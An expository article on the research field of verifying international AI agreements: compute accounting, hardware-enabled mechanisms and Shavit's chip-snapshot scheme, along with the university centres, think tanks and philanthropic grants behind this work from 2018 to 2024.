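# The organizations and funders behind research on verifying international AI agreements

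## What verifying an AI agreement means and who studies it

Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping to it. Arms control has depended on it for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks what states declare about their nuclear activities, and the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly. If governments agree to limit or disclose some of their artificial intelligence (AI) development, each will want evidence that the others have kept their promises. Since 2018 a small set of university centres, think tanks, nonprofit teams and hardware companies has studied how to get that evidence, largely with money from a few philanthropic foundations. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) found only a handful of papers from 2023 to 2025 that explicitly studied verification for frontier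 AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

Definitions of verification vary slightly. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines it as any process by which states can assess each other's compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines a verification mechanism as one that gives a party greater confidence that the other is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Neither definition requires certainty. Enforcement, the action that follows a breach, is separate from verification. The IAEA, for example, verifies compliance and refers apparent breaches to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. Researchers also use two terms from computer security, "Prover" for the party trying to show that it complies and "Verifier" for the party checking. In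 an agreement between two states, each may have to be both.

### A worked example

Two states might agree to declare every training run that uses more than 10²⁵ operations. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) put the training of the most powerful models of 2024 at about that many operations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might get 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, a run at the threshold takes about 290,000 chip-days, which is 10,000 chips running for about a month or 5,000 for about two.

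Each state needs to know how many such chips the other has and where they are. Owners are easier to trace than locations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, but that the data centres it has identified hold only 15 per cent of the total. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so a government with inspectors and an intelligence service should do better, but the gap is still wide. About 3.4 million chips belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners, not counting 1.1 million attributed to China, and the 10,000 chips in the example are 0.3 per cent of that mixture. Satellites may not help much at this scale, because Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection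 at about 10 megawatts, roughly the draw of 10,000 H100s. A state that did the run on 5,000 chips over two months would fall below that limit.

Each state also needs to know what the chips did, which is harder. Inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace that separates a permitted computation from a forbidden one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) treats this as the main reason for putting controls on the chips themselves. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early solution. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and the developer would keep enough records to prove which training run had produced them. Monitoring the chip supply chain would stop anyone from amassing untracked chips.

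Scher and Thiergart describe a related method, compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of its work, the other side re-runs a sample to check it, and the operator then shows that too little chip time remains for a violation. A centre with 20,000 H100s has 600,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. If checked records cover 350,000 of them, 250,000 are left, which is too few for a run that needs 290,000. However, the accounting has to cover all of a state's data centres over several months, because a developer can split a run between sites. The number of chip-days a run needs also depends on the assumed efficiency. At the chip's full speed, the same run would take only 116,000 chip-days and would fit into the remaining 250,000 twice. Baker and colleagues list the best achievable efficiency of a given cluster among the problems that still need research.

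A state that wanted to cheat on this agreement could understate a declared run, use a known data centre for an undeclared run, or leave a data centre off the list. Baker and colleagues assume it would choose the method least likely to be detected, so a verification system is about as strong as its weakest check. Under a stricter agreement that also limited what the models could do, each side would have to test the declared models as well.

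Both states have reasons to withhold the information that would settle these questions. Full declarations of what the chips ran would include model weights, training code and user data, which are AI companies' core property and may later become a strategic asset. Baker and colleagues regard the number and location of chips as less sensitive. They concede that a rival could use such a list to choose military targets, but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief for policymakers by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, is more cautious. It describes the conflict between transparency and security as sharpest where even basic facts such as location could reveal something of strategic value.

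The state doing the checking also has secrets to protect. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, gives the example of a test that measures a model's knowledge of biological weapons. The test may itself contain that knowledge, and a developer who saw it beforehand could train the model to pass.

Much of the technical research therefore aims at workload attestation, which means proving what computation a chip has performed without revealing the model or the data. Recent Nvidia chips already support a limited form of this called confidential computing, in which two parties run a program they have both inspected on data that neither shows the other. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated such an exchange. Harack thinks this is good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break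 it. An agreement between rivals has to withstand such attempts.

### Three families of methods

Wasil and colleagues sort ten verification methods by the cooperation they require. National technical means are ways a state can monitor another without its consent, such as satellite imagery, customs data and intelligence. In the example, these could help find a data centre but would reveal little about the runs inside it.

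Access by inspectors means that officials visit data centres, chip factories and AI developers to count equipment, read records and interview staff. Past agreements suggest that the number of parties would affect who makes these visits. According to Uppsala University's *Who Watches?*, which covers 31 agreements, the parties themselves did the checking in 58 of 61 bilateral mechanisms. Outside bodies were common only in agreements with more than two parties.

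Hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) are changes to AI chips, or to the software running on them, that let others check or limit how the chips are used. For example, a chip could confirm its rough location by exchanging timed signals with servers in known places, though anyone who extracted the chip's private key could fake the reply. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a secure processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure that can check or enforce many different rules on an AI chip.

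The methods that would reveal the most about a computation are the least ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, catalogues 20 hardware mechanisms and complains that policy proposals cite them with little examination of the engineering. The UN board reports expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars, for production at scale, to impossibility. Scher and Thiergart find some reassurance in the fact that inspectors with physical access can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist. But a state has to let the inspectors in, so much of the difficulty becomes political rather than technical.

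### Why researchers check compute

All these methods focus mainly on chips, except the most general ones, such as interviews. An agreement could in principle count electricity, data or algorithms instead. But Baker and colleagues argue that electricity has too many other uses, and that data and algorithms take up so little physical space that accounting for them would require far more intrusive searches.

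The UN board cites five properties of compute in support of the same choice. Compute is *necessary* for training frontier models, and the amount they need has doubled about every six months for a decade. It is *detectable* because training at that scale fills large buildings with equipment. It is *excludable* because a government can keep a chip from a buyer, whereas anyone who has an algorithm can copy it. It is *quantifiable* in operations per second, memory and connections between devices. It is *concentrated* because one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. An earlier paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), lists the last four properties in nearly the same words.

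Of these properties, concentration looks the most durable, because the supply chain has other narrow points besides TSMC. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Detectability looks less durable, because better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with fewer chips, which are easier to house in ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the relevant amount of compute shrank, the search for hidden sites would fail first, while checks on known sites and newly made chips would work for longer. Baker and colleagues accept that monitoring chips could not indefinitely prevent a given capability from spreading. Verification would cover the newest and largest systems and give governments time to prepare defences before others could build the same thing.

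Excludability also has a political drawback, because some governments already use it against others through export controls. A few researchers have begun to look beyond compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines the harder case of an agreement that limits research itself.

### Who does the work

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe AI verification as a field that has only recently emerged and name three major works in it: a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California by Scher and Thiergart, one from the University of Oxford by Harack and colleagues, and one from the think tank RAND by Baker and colleagues.

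The word "verification" also covers the work of many more organizations that audit AI systems in some sense. Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, distinguishes a developer's checks on a system it controls from an outsider's checks on a system someone else controls. An outsider's checks are easier within one country, where an auditor can have legal authority, than between states, which have no such power over each other. The table below therefore lists only groups that have written or paid for work on checking agreements between states. It excludes, for example, the "independent verification organizations" in Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, which belong to a market-based approach to AI governance in general.

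| Kind | Group | Connection with the subject |
|---|---|---|
| University centre | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Led the report by Harack and colleagues on five families of agreement |
| University centre | Oxford Hardware AI Governance Lab | Contributed to the design by Cankaya and colleagues for recording data-centre traffic |
| University centre | Alva Myrdal Centre, Uppsala | Studies who carried out inspections under past arms control agreements |
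| University centre | James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies | Arms control specialists; supplied an author of the Oxford report |
| Think tank | RAND | Employed three of the five authors of Baker and colleagues |
| Think tank | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Two of its researchers contributed to the Oxford report |
| Think tank | Center for a New American Security | Supplied an author of the Oxford report |
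| Think tank | Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | Supplied an author of the Oxford report |
| Nonprofit technical team | MIRI Technical Governance Team | Produced the report by Scher and Thiergart and, in November 2025, an example of an international agreement |
| Nonprofit technical team | AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute | Supplied an author of both the RAND and the Oxford reports |
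| Nonprofit technical team | SaferAI | Contributed to the design by Cankaya and colleagues |
| Nonprofit technical team | Existential Risk Observatory | Published the comparison of eight proposals by Koopmanschap and Barten |
| Hardware builder | Amodo Design | Engineering company; published work on verifying AI training and use in June 2026 |
| Convenor of dialogues | Safe AI Forum | Convenes the International Dialogues on AI Safety; supplied an author of the Oxford report |
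| Funder | Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | British government agency; commissioned the FlexHEG report by Petrie and colleagues |

An organization can be listed in the table without having an institutional programme on verification. Several think tanks appear because one employee helped with the Oxford report, whose 27 authors did not all endorse every claim in it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, by contrast, has published steadily on the subject into September 2026. "Technical governance" in its name means technical research to make AI rules checkable or enforceable.

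How a group gets its money affects how freely it can choose its questions. General support, a grant to an organization that isn't tied to a project, leaves the choice largely to the staff. In a request for proposals, a funder publicly states which work it wants to pay for, and applicants have to shape their plans to fit. With a commission such as ARIA's, the funder goes further and sets the subject in advance.

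Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who share beliefs and methods and whom policymakers consult on a technical matter. The researchers in this field meet part of that description, since the UN board drew on a roundtable that included Baker, Harack, Scher and Trager. The board's case for compute is therefore hardly independent of theirs. It is less clear whether the researchers share enough beliefs. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a draft written to provoke corrections from other specialists, attributes the field's slow progress partly to a lack of shared vision and partly to a shortage of people.

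## 2018 to 2022: university centres and company policy staff set the first questions

Research on verifying AI agreements began as a small topic within AI governance, the study of the institutions and rules that shape how people build and use AI. Allan Dafoe, then an assistant professor of political science at Yale, was one of the field's founders. In CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution*, the notice for a talk at Stanford University, he asked how states could overcome dangerous rivalry, "in particular an international arms race". By 2018 he was leading a group on such questions at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford University centre. He said the group had almost a dozen people in an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*. The group became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It left FHI in June 2021 to become an independent organization,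 according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*.

Several other groups took up related questions. The University of Cambridge had two centres, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Georgetown University in Washington opened the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2019. OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, employed policy researchers, including Miles Brundage. People in these groups read each other's drafts, wrote together and sometimes moved from one group to another.

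### Dafoe's research agenda

Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) set out the questions he wanted researchers to study. He wrote for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists "who prioritize addressing extreme stakes", and concentrated on catastrophic risks, including a race in which countries or companies neglected safety to stay ahead. About three of the agenda's more than 50 pages deal with how states might avoid or end a race by agreement.

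Dafoe conjectured that states would be more likely to cooperate if they saw a strong common interest in an agreement, trusted each other in other matters and had the same idea of what compliance meant. It would also help if they could verify compliance easily, publicly and quickly, would suffer little harm from being cheated, and had little to gain from cheating. He thought AI compared badly with other fields on everything except common interest and trust. His optimism about trust rested partly on relations between China and the West, which in 2018 he considered fairly cooperative by the standards of past arms races. He hoped that "creative technical possibilities" would make compliance easier to verify, but did not say what they might be.

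He then described four kinds of international body, each with more power than the one before:

- A safety agency would set standards, so that everyone knew what counted as compliance. Dafoe considered this feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing.
- A body modelled on the IAEA or the World Trade Organization would also verify compliance, rule on breaches and authorize states to impose sanctions.
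- A stronger institution would have the means to enforce the rules itself.
- The strongest would control the dangerous technology directly. Dafoe's model was the Atomic Development Authority, a body that American planners proposed in 1946 to take charge of nuclear materials. For AI it would mean a global project with a monopoly on development, largely outside the control of the great powers.

Dafoe asked whether great powers would ever give up enough authority to such a body, and how its designers could keep it from becoming totalitarian. He suggested that researchers study the failure of the 1946 plans and the arms control efforts that led to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. For the treaty, he cited an article by the political scientist Emanuel Adler on the epistemic communities behind nuclear arms control, so the field's reading included from the start the idea that a few experts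 could help make a treaty possible.

Dafoe's agenda left two gaps that matter for verification. It discussed checking mainly as a job for a third party, whereas in past agreements between two states the parties nearly always did the checking themselves. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, but the agenda's pages on inspection did not specify what AI inspectors would measure. Dafoe mentioned compute elsewhere, as an asset that a laboratory or a state might keep from its rivals.

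### Making companies' claims checkable

Two years later, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report mainly about companies, proposed something to count. It started from the complaint that AI developers had published many ethical principles but gave outsiders few ways to tell whether they followed them. The report grew out of an April 2019 workshop in San Francisco with 35 participants. It defines a verifiable claim as a statement that is precise enough to be false and that evidence can support or undermine. For example, a user might want to check a promise about privacy, or a developer might want to check that its competitors aren't cutting corners on safety.

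Brundage and colleagues discussed ten mechanisms and attached a recommendation to each.

| Kind | Mechanism | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Audits by third parties | A task force should study how to conduct and fund them |
| Institutional | Red-team exercises, in which people attack a system to find its flaws | Developers should run them and share their methods |
| Institutional | Bounties for people who report bias or safety flaws | Developers should try them out |
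| Institutional | Sharing of AI incidents | Developers should disclose more, including through joint channels |
| Software | Audit trails, or logs of how a system was built and used | Standards bodies should help develop requirements for safety-critical uses |
| Software | Interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its outputs | Developers and funders should support work that helps with risk assessment and audits |
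| Software | Machine learning that protects private data | Developers should share tools and measure them against common standards |
| Hardware | Secure hardware | Industry and academia should develop security features for AI chips or agree on best practices |
| Hardware | Precise measurement of compute | At least one laboratory should account for a single project in great detail |
| Hardware | Compute for academic researchers | Governments should fund much more of it |

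The institutional mechanisms depend heavily on access. An auditor can examine confidential material and report whether a developer's claim is true without publishing the material. This works less well between rival states, which is one reason later researchers put so much effort into hardware.

The hardware proposals relied on two existing techniques, secure enclaves and remote attestation. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer that protects a program and its data even if an attacker has broken into the rest of the machine. Remote attestation lets someone at a distance check what a computer is doing. The computer uses a stored secret key to sign a measurement, such as which version of a program is running, and the other party checks the signature. Later research on workload attestation extends this idea.

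In 2020 enclaves were available on general-purpose processors, but developers were increasingly training their models on specialized chips. In one test that Brundage and colleagues cite, using an enclave lengthened each pass through the training data from 12.3 to 12.9 minutes and lowered the finished model's accuracy from 92.4 to 90.8 per cent. They expected design work to be the bigger expense, because every new type of AI chip might need its own security features. They thought it especially promising to guarantee that a model would never leave a particular chip.

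Recent Nvidia chips support confidential computing, which was part of what the report recommended. However, Brundage and colleagues were mainly concerned with theft and privacy, not with a state tampering with its own chips, and they acknowledged that researchers had already defeated some enclaves.

Compute measurement was closer to what a treaty would need. Developers had no standard way to report how much computation a project used. A simple count of operations could mislead, because an 8-bit calculation makes different demands on a chip than a 64-bit one. Developers also built on already trained models, which made it unclear how much of the earlier computation to include.

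Brundage and colleagues suggested that, if laboratories solved these problems, an auditor could compare an organization's total computing power with the amount it reported for the project under audit. A large difference might reveal undisclosed work. The compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart proposed in 2024 applies the same reasoning to whole data centres and states. Brundage and colleagues were much more tentative in 2020. They wanted a pilot project, were unsure whether standard measurements would prove practical, and did not support making comprehensive reports compulsory for everyone.

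They wanted academics to have compute so that people without a financial interest could test companies' claims, if necessary by rebuilding a system. States face a similar problem, because a government that wants to re-run a sample of another's training work needs suitable chips of its own.

### From company claims to arms control

The 2020 report covers agreements between states only in a short appendix. According to the appendix, states mostly enforce such agreements by threatening to respond in kind. Arms control is therefore more likely to work if the line between permitted and prohibited weapons is clear, if a weapon's horror outweighs its military value, if states can check each other's compliance, and if only a few states need to take part. Dafoe's list had also included clear rules and easy verification. The comparison of horror with military value was new and suited the appendix's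 main example, a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

The appendix then explains why hardware might be easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. A chip can perform only a finite number of operations per second, and its maker needs physical materials that inspectors can count and track. Code, data and trained models, by contrast, cost almost nothing to copy. Brundage and colleagues therefore called hardware "uniquely governable, at least in principle".

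They warned that the discussion was exploratory and that anyone acting on it would face major practical difficulties. They imagined a bottleneck in the manufacture of autonomous weapons, whereas later proposals mostly try to detect or limit the training of very large models. Counting chips works better for large training runs, which need thousands of chips for weeks. A weapon can run on far fewer, and counting a country's chips is of little help in learning what its weapons do.

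At CSET, Saif Khan, Carrick Flynn and their colleagues made the case for compute more concrete by studying which countries and companies supplied the designs, machines and factories behind advanced chips. If only a few firms can carry out an essential step, a government can watch those firms instead of searching the world for finished chips. It can record new chips as they leave the factory and try to follow them to their owners. Khan and Flynn also co-wrote the 2020 report.

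But the same bottleneck can be used for export controls or for verification. A country that controls it, alone or with allies, can cut off a rival's supply without the rival's agreement. Verification requires the rival to accept a count of its chips, which it may be less willing to do after losing access to new ones. CSET's position encouraged a focus on export controls. Its stated goals included assessing technology in countries "of interest to U.S. policy communities" and giving those communities practical options, and American officials could act on an export control sooner than on a treaty that nobody was negotiating.

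### The authors and their employers

The 2020 report had 59 authors, from a wider range of institutions than the four groups at the centre of the field. Its title page lists ten at OpenAI and ten at Oxford, five of them at FHI. Six were at Cambridge, including three in both CSER and the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and another six were at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Google employed five and CSET four, and the rest included people from Stanford, Intel, RAND and the Center for a New American Security.

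OpenAI, FHI, the two Cambridge centres and CSET supplied 22 of the 59 authors. Of the five lead authors, two were at OpenAI, two were at the Cambridge centres, and the fifth had done part of her work at OpenAI. OpenAI staff therefore helped decide which inspection methods deserved study, although outsiders might one day inspect OpenAI itself. Their jobs gave them useful knowledge of how developers work, and they did recommend outside audits. However, none of the recommendations would have forced a developer to do anything without further action by a government or a standards body.

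No author listed a government department or a Chinese institution as an employer. The report acknowledges that fewer than a third of the workshop participants were women, and its authors wished for more geographic and political diversity. They said they gradually narrowed the subject from trust in general to verifiable claims, partly to stay within their expertise. Contributors other than the lead authors did not necessarily endorse the whole text.

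### The first grants

Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, was the largest funder of GovAI and CSET in these years. These are its main grants to the two organizations before 2023.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55,000,000 over five years | To launch the centre |
| May 2020 | GovAI | $450,000 | General support |
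| January 2021 | CSET | $8,000,000 | General support |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38,920,000 over three years | General support |
| December 2021 | GovAI | $2,537,600 over two years | Research and training people for the field |
| September 2022 | GovAI | $50,532 | Workshop on compute strategy |

CSET received about $102 million of this $105 million. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains the founding grant. Open Philanthropy thought that national security officials paid too much attention to technological superiority and too little to accidents and arms races, and wanted them to get better advice. It was confident in the grant largely because of CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, who had run the research agency of the American intelligence services. It worried that the grant might be premature, or might provoke harmful regulation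 by drawing attention to AI and security. The explanation does not mention verifying agreements.

CSET later received smaller sums from elsewhere. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records one of $3 million in March 2022 for CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity. Sources differ slightly on the size of the August 2021 grant, and an article on CSET's website gives it as $42 million. Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy, describes the $8 million grant as extra money particularly for work on security and AI.

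GovAI had more funders but far less money. In *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, Dafoe (2018) thanked the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute as well as Open Philanthropy. According to the EA Forum page, by July 2022 GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and a little more than $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy had given about four-fifths of the total from these three. The grants had broad purposes. Open Philanthropy reported that GovAI would spend the 2020 grant on visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher, and the larger grant that followed was partly meant to bring new people into the field.

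Only the workshop grant was explicitly about governing compute. According to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI — Compute Strategy Workshop*, the workshop brought together specialists in chip design, infrastructure for large models, and governance to discuss how compute governance could reduce existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The grant was about 0.05 per cent of the total in the table. That percentage may understate the money that reached the subject, because general support may have paid for related research that the grant descriptions don't mention. Still, before 2023 Open Philanthropy mostly funded institutions whose staff could choose to study verification, and funded hardly any defined programmes of verification research.

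Open Philanthropy's influence came partly through personal connections. In his agenda, Dafoe thanks Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the CSET grant, and Holden Karnofsky, who had set out Open Philanthropy's case for funding work on AI. Helen Toner worked at Open Philanthropy before becoming a research affiliate of GovAI and then CSET's director of strategy, and she co-authored the 2020 report. These connections show that funders and researchers were discussing the subject before most of the grants existed, though not that the funder dictated anyone's questions.

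### Who went on to write about verification

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper, most clearly shows the influence of the 2020 report. It set out four of the five properties now used to justify a focus on compute. Ten of its 19 authors had worked on the earlier report, including Girish Sastry, Haydn Belfield, Shahar Avin and Brundage. They carried over the argument that hardware is easier to count than software, and applied it to the training of frontier models.

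Only one of the 59, Brundage, worked on any of the three major verification reports of 2024 and 2025. He co-authored both the RAND and the Oxford reports. Robert Trager, whom Dafoe had thanked in 2018, was second author of the Oxford report. Neither of the MIRI report's two authors had contributed to the 2020 work. The early groups therefore passed on a way of framing the problem more than a team of verification specialists. Matheny also links the early groups to RAND, since he became its president in 2022, three years before its researchers published their report.

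## 2023 and 2024: proposals for international bodies and the first designs for checking compliance

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by mid-2023 politicians, the UN Secretary-General and the heads of several AI companies were calling for international rules on AI. In response, political scientists and lawyers designed international bodies that might make and oversee the rules, and a few other researchers, mostly students and early-career fellows, studied how to tell whether a state or company was obeying them.

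### Four bodies for advanced AI

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight jobs that might need doing internationally, including safety research, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips. It then groups them under four possible bodies.

| Proposed body | Job | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish a scientific position on the opportunities and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Little research to draw on; political pressure |
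| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), IAEA | Standards take a long time to agree; states may not join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and give poorer countries access to it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Dangerous technology may spread; recipients may lack the means to use it |
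| AI Safety Project | Run joint safety research on a large scale | CERN, the particle physics laboratory | Companies may refuse access to their models |

Dafoe's 2018 agenda ranked possible bodies by their power, up to one with a monopoly on dangerous AI. Dafoe also co-wrote the 2023 paper, which instead divides the bodies by function and gives none of them the power to enforce rules by itself.

Only the Governance Organization would check compliance, and Ho and colleagues described several ways it might do so. States could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The organization could audit whether states had adopted good regulations and were enforcing them. Its inspectors could also look for large data centres and visit them, somewhat as the IAEA does with nuclear sites. Ho and colleagues expected more intrusive monitoring to be harder to agree on. They thought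 adequate monitoring between geopolitical rivals would be very difficult, but had some hope because major powers might share an interest in safety.

Three of the 11 authors, including Dafoe, worked at Google DeepMind. Brundage worked at OpenAI and Gillian Hadfield was a contractor there, so five of the 11 had ties to companies that the Governance Organization would oversee. The others were at universities, and Trager also worked at GovAI.

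### Certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) described one such organization in detail. Their proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries instead of companies. It would cover only civilian AI, not systems that states build for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. Trager and colleagues expected progress on governing military AI to be slower.

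They borrowed much of the scheme from aviation. ICAO audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. It can't ground an aircraft, but the American aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. The equivalent for AI would work as follows:

1. Countries with leading AI industries set up regulators at home and help other countries do the same.
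2. A group of these countries founds the IAIO, which develops minimum standards with national regulators and companies.
3. Each country writes the standards into its own law. Trager and colleagues sketched three kinds of licence: for frontier models above a threshold such as 10²⁴ operations, for companies that train large models, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 specialized chips. Data centres would have to account for all the chips they bought and report customers who were training frontier models.
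4. The IAIO examines each country's laws and its ability to enforce them, and certifies the countries that pass.
5. Certified countries refuse to import products that involve AI from uncertified ones. They may also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to them.
6. As an option, the IAIO makes these trade bans a condition of certification.

Trade would give states a reason to join. If most large markets took part, a country that stayed out would lose customers for its AI services and for goods its companies made with AI, and it might also lose its supply of chips. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary on GovAI's website, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggested that a few major players could start the scheme and draw others in.

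The optional sixth step deals with a common weakness of international agreements, which is that each government would rather leave the burden of punishing violators to the others. Under the IAIO, a country that failed to apply the bans could lose its own certificate. Governments would therefore enforce the rules by default and would have to act together to avoid doing so. But this version would take more political will to launch, and if one key market left, others might too.

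It is also unclear how well import bans would work for AI. A customs officer can't see which AI model helped to design a gearbox, whereas an airport can identify a foreign airline's aircraft. Trager and colleagues described a similar problem in forestry, where certified timber looks the same as any other, so auditors follow it from the forest to the shop. They acknowledged that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further to handle it.

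The IAIO would mostly inspect regulators and leave each country to monitor the companies based there. Trager and colleagues reasoned that staff who inspected the most advanced companies would probably learn their technical secrets and might pass them on. Only countries without the capacity to monitor their own companies would ask the IAIO to do it for them.

This arrangement protects secrets, but it is much less useful for an agreement between rivals. The United States would check American companies and China would check Chinese ones, and each might have reasons to be lenient. An audit can show that a regulator has the staff and legal powers it needs, but it is far less likely to reveal that the regulator is helping to hide a training run.

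Trager and colleagues offered partial remedies. The IAIO could keep a register of who owned AI chips and where they were. States could give it intelligence in confidence, as they have done with the IAEA since the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear sites after the Gulf War. A leading state could itself monitor companies abroad, although Trager and colleagues warned that this would be controversial.

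The 12 authors worked mainly at universities, GovAI and the Legal Priorities Project (now the Institute for Law and AI). Two were at Microsoft. Ho, Trager and Allison Carnegie of Columbia University worked on both this report and the paper on four institutions. GovAI, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, CSER at Cambridge and the Institute for Law and AI all promoted the report on their websites, so someone counting publications by organization could easily count it four times.

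The report urged states to agree on the organization's structure within six months of a global summit. Governments held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 but did not create an IAIO.

### Forty-nine proposals

By then there were enough proposals to need a catalogue. The Institute for Law and AI's literature review, *International AI Institutions*, covers 49 proposals for new bodies and sorts them into seven models:

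- building scientific consensus, as the IPCC does on climate change
- building political consensus and setting norms, as the G7 and the OECD do
- coordinating policy and regulation
- enforcing standards or restrictions
- stabilizing crises and responding to emergencies
- conducting joint research
- distributing the benefits of AI or access to it

The four bodies in Ho and colleagues' paper cover most of this list, but not political forums or emergency response. Verification, which isn't a separate model, would mostly be part of enforcing standards or restrictions, though a body that coordinated regulation might also need it.

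The review describes new institutions as only one way to govern AI internationally. Countries could also rely on domestic laws that affect companies abroad, apply existing international law, or give existing organizations more to do. It warns that governments have recently tended to extend existing rules and bodies instead of creating new ones, and that the United States has moved towards agreements that aren't legally binding. Some critics object even to copying the IPCC, one of the more modest models, because almost two decades of international scientific assessments preceded it, whereas experts still disagree widely about the risks of AI.

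José Jaime Villalobos, a co-author of the review, had also worked on the IAIO report.

### Reading a chip's history

In 2023 Shavit, then a doctoral student at Harvard, published the most detailed early design for checking training runs. He asked what an inspector could learn from the chips, and he wanted the design to work even against government hackers.

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers divide its weights among many. In Shavit's scheme, each chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, would pause the chip at random moments and copy the chip's share of the weights to the developer's storage. The moments have to be random because a developer could otherwise load harmless weights just before each copy. The chip would also compute a hash of the copy, which is a short code that anyone can recompute from the same data but that is practically impossible to produce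 from different data. Inspectors would collect the hashes without seeing the weights, and the developer couldn't later substitute other weights because they wouldn't match the hashes.

The developer would also keep a training transcript for each run, containing the training data in order, the settings, and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. When an inspector found a hash on a chip, the developer would have to produce the transcript of the run it came from.

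Repeating an entire run to test the transcript would take as much computation as the original, so the inspector would pick a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeat only the training between them. The inspector would then check whether the distance ‖W − W′‖ between the later checkpoint in the transcript, W, and the reproduced one, W′, is below a small tolerance. The two would rarely match exactly, because small hardware errors build up during training. Both sides would run the test on a group of chips that both trusted, cut off from outside networks so that the developer's data couldn't leak.

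Inspectors also need to know which chips exist. Shavit proposed that a consortium of governments record new chips at the factory and keep a directory of their owners. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips advanced enough to train AI efficiently. Inspectors would choose chips at random from the directory, check their serial numbers and stored hashes, and look for signs of tampering. A developer that didn't want inspectors in its buildings could send the chips to a neutral site.

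Random sampling keeps the number of inspections manageable. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and secretly spends a year on a training run of about 10²⁵ operations. At full speed the run needs only 314 of the chips, or 0.31 per cent. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip used in the run has a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one in any 30-day period. Inspecting a randomly chosen chip would therefore expose the run with a probability q of about 0.3 per cent. The chance that n inspections all miss the run is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 10 per cent when n is 771. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching the run over the year, inspectors would have to check about 63 chips every 30 days. Shavit's calculation applies to runs of at least twice the permitted size, because a snapshot saved before a run passes the limit doesn't show a violation.

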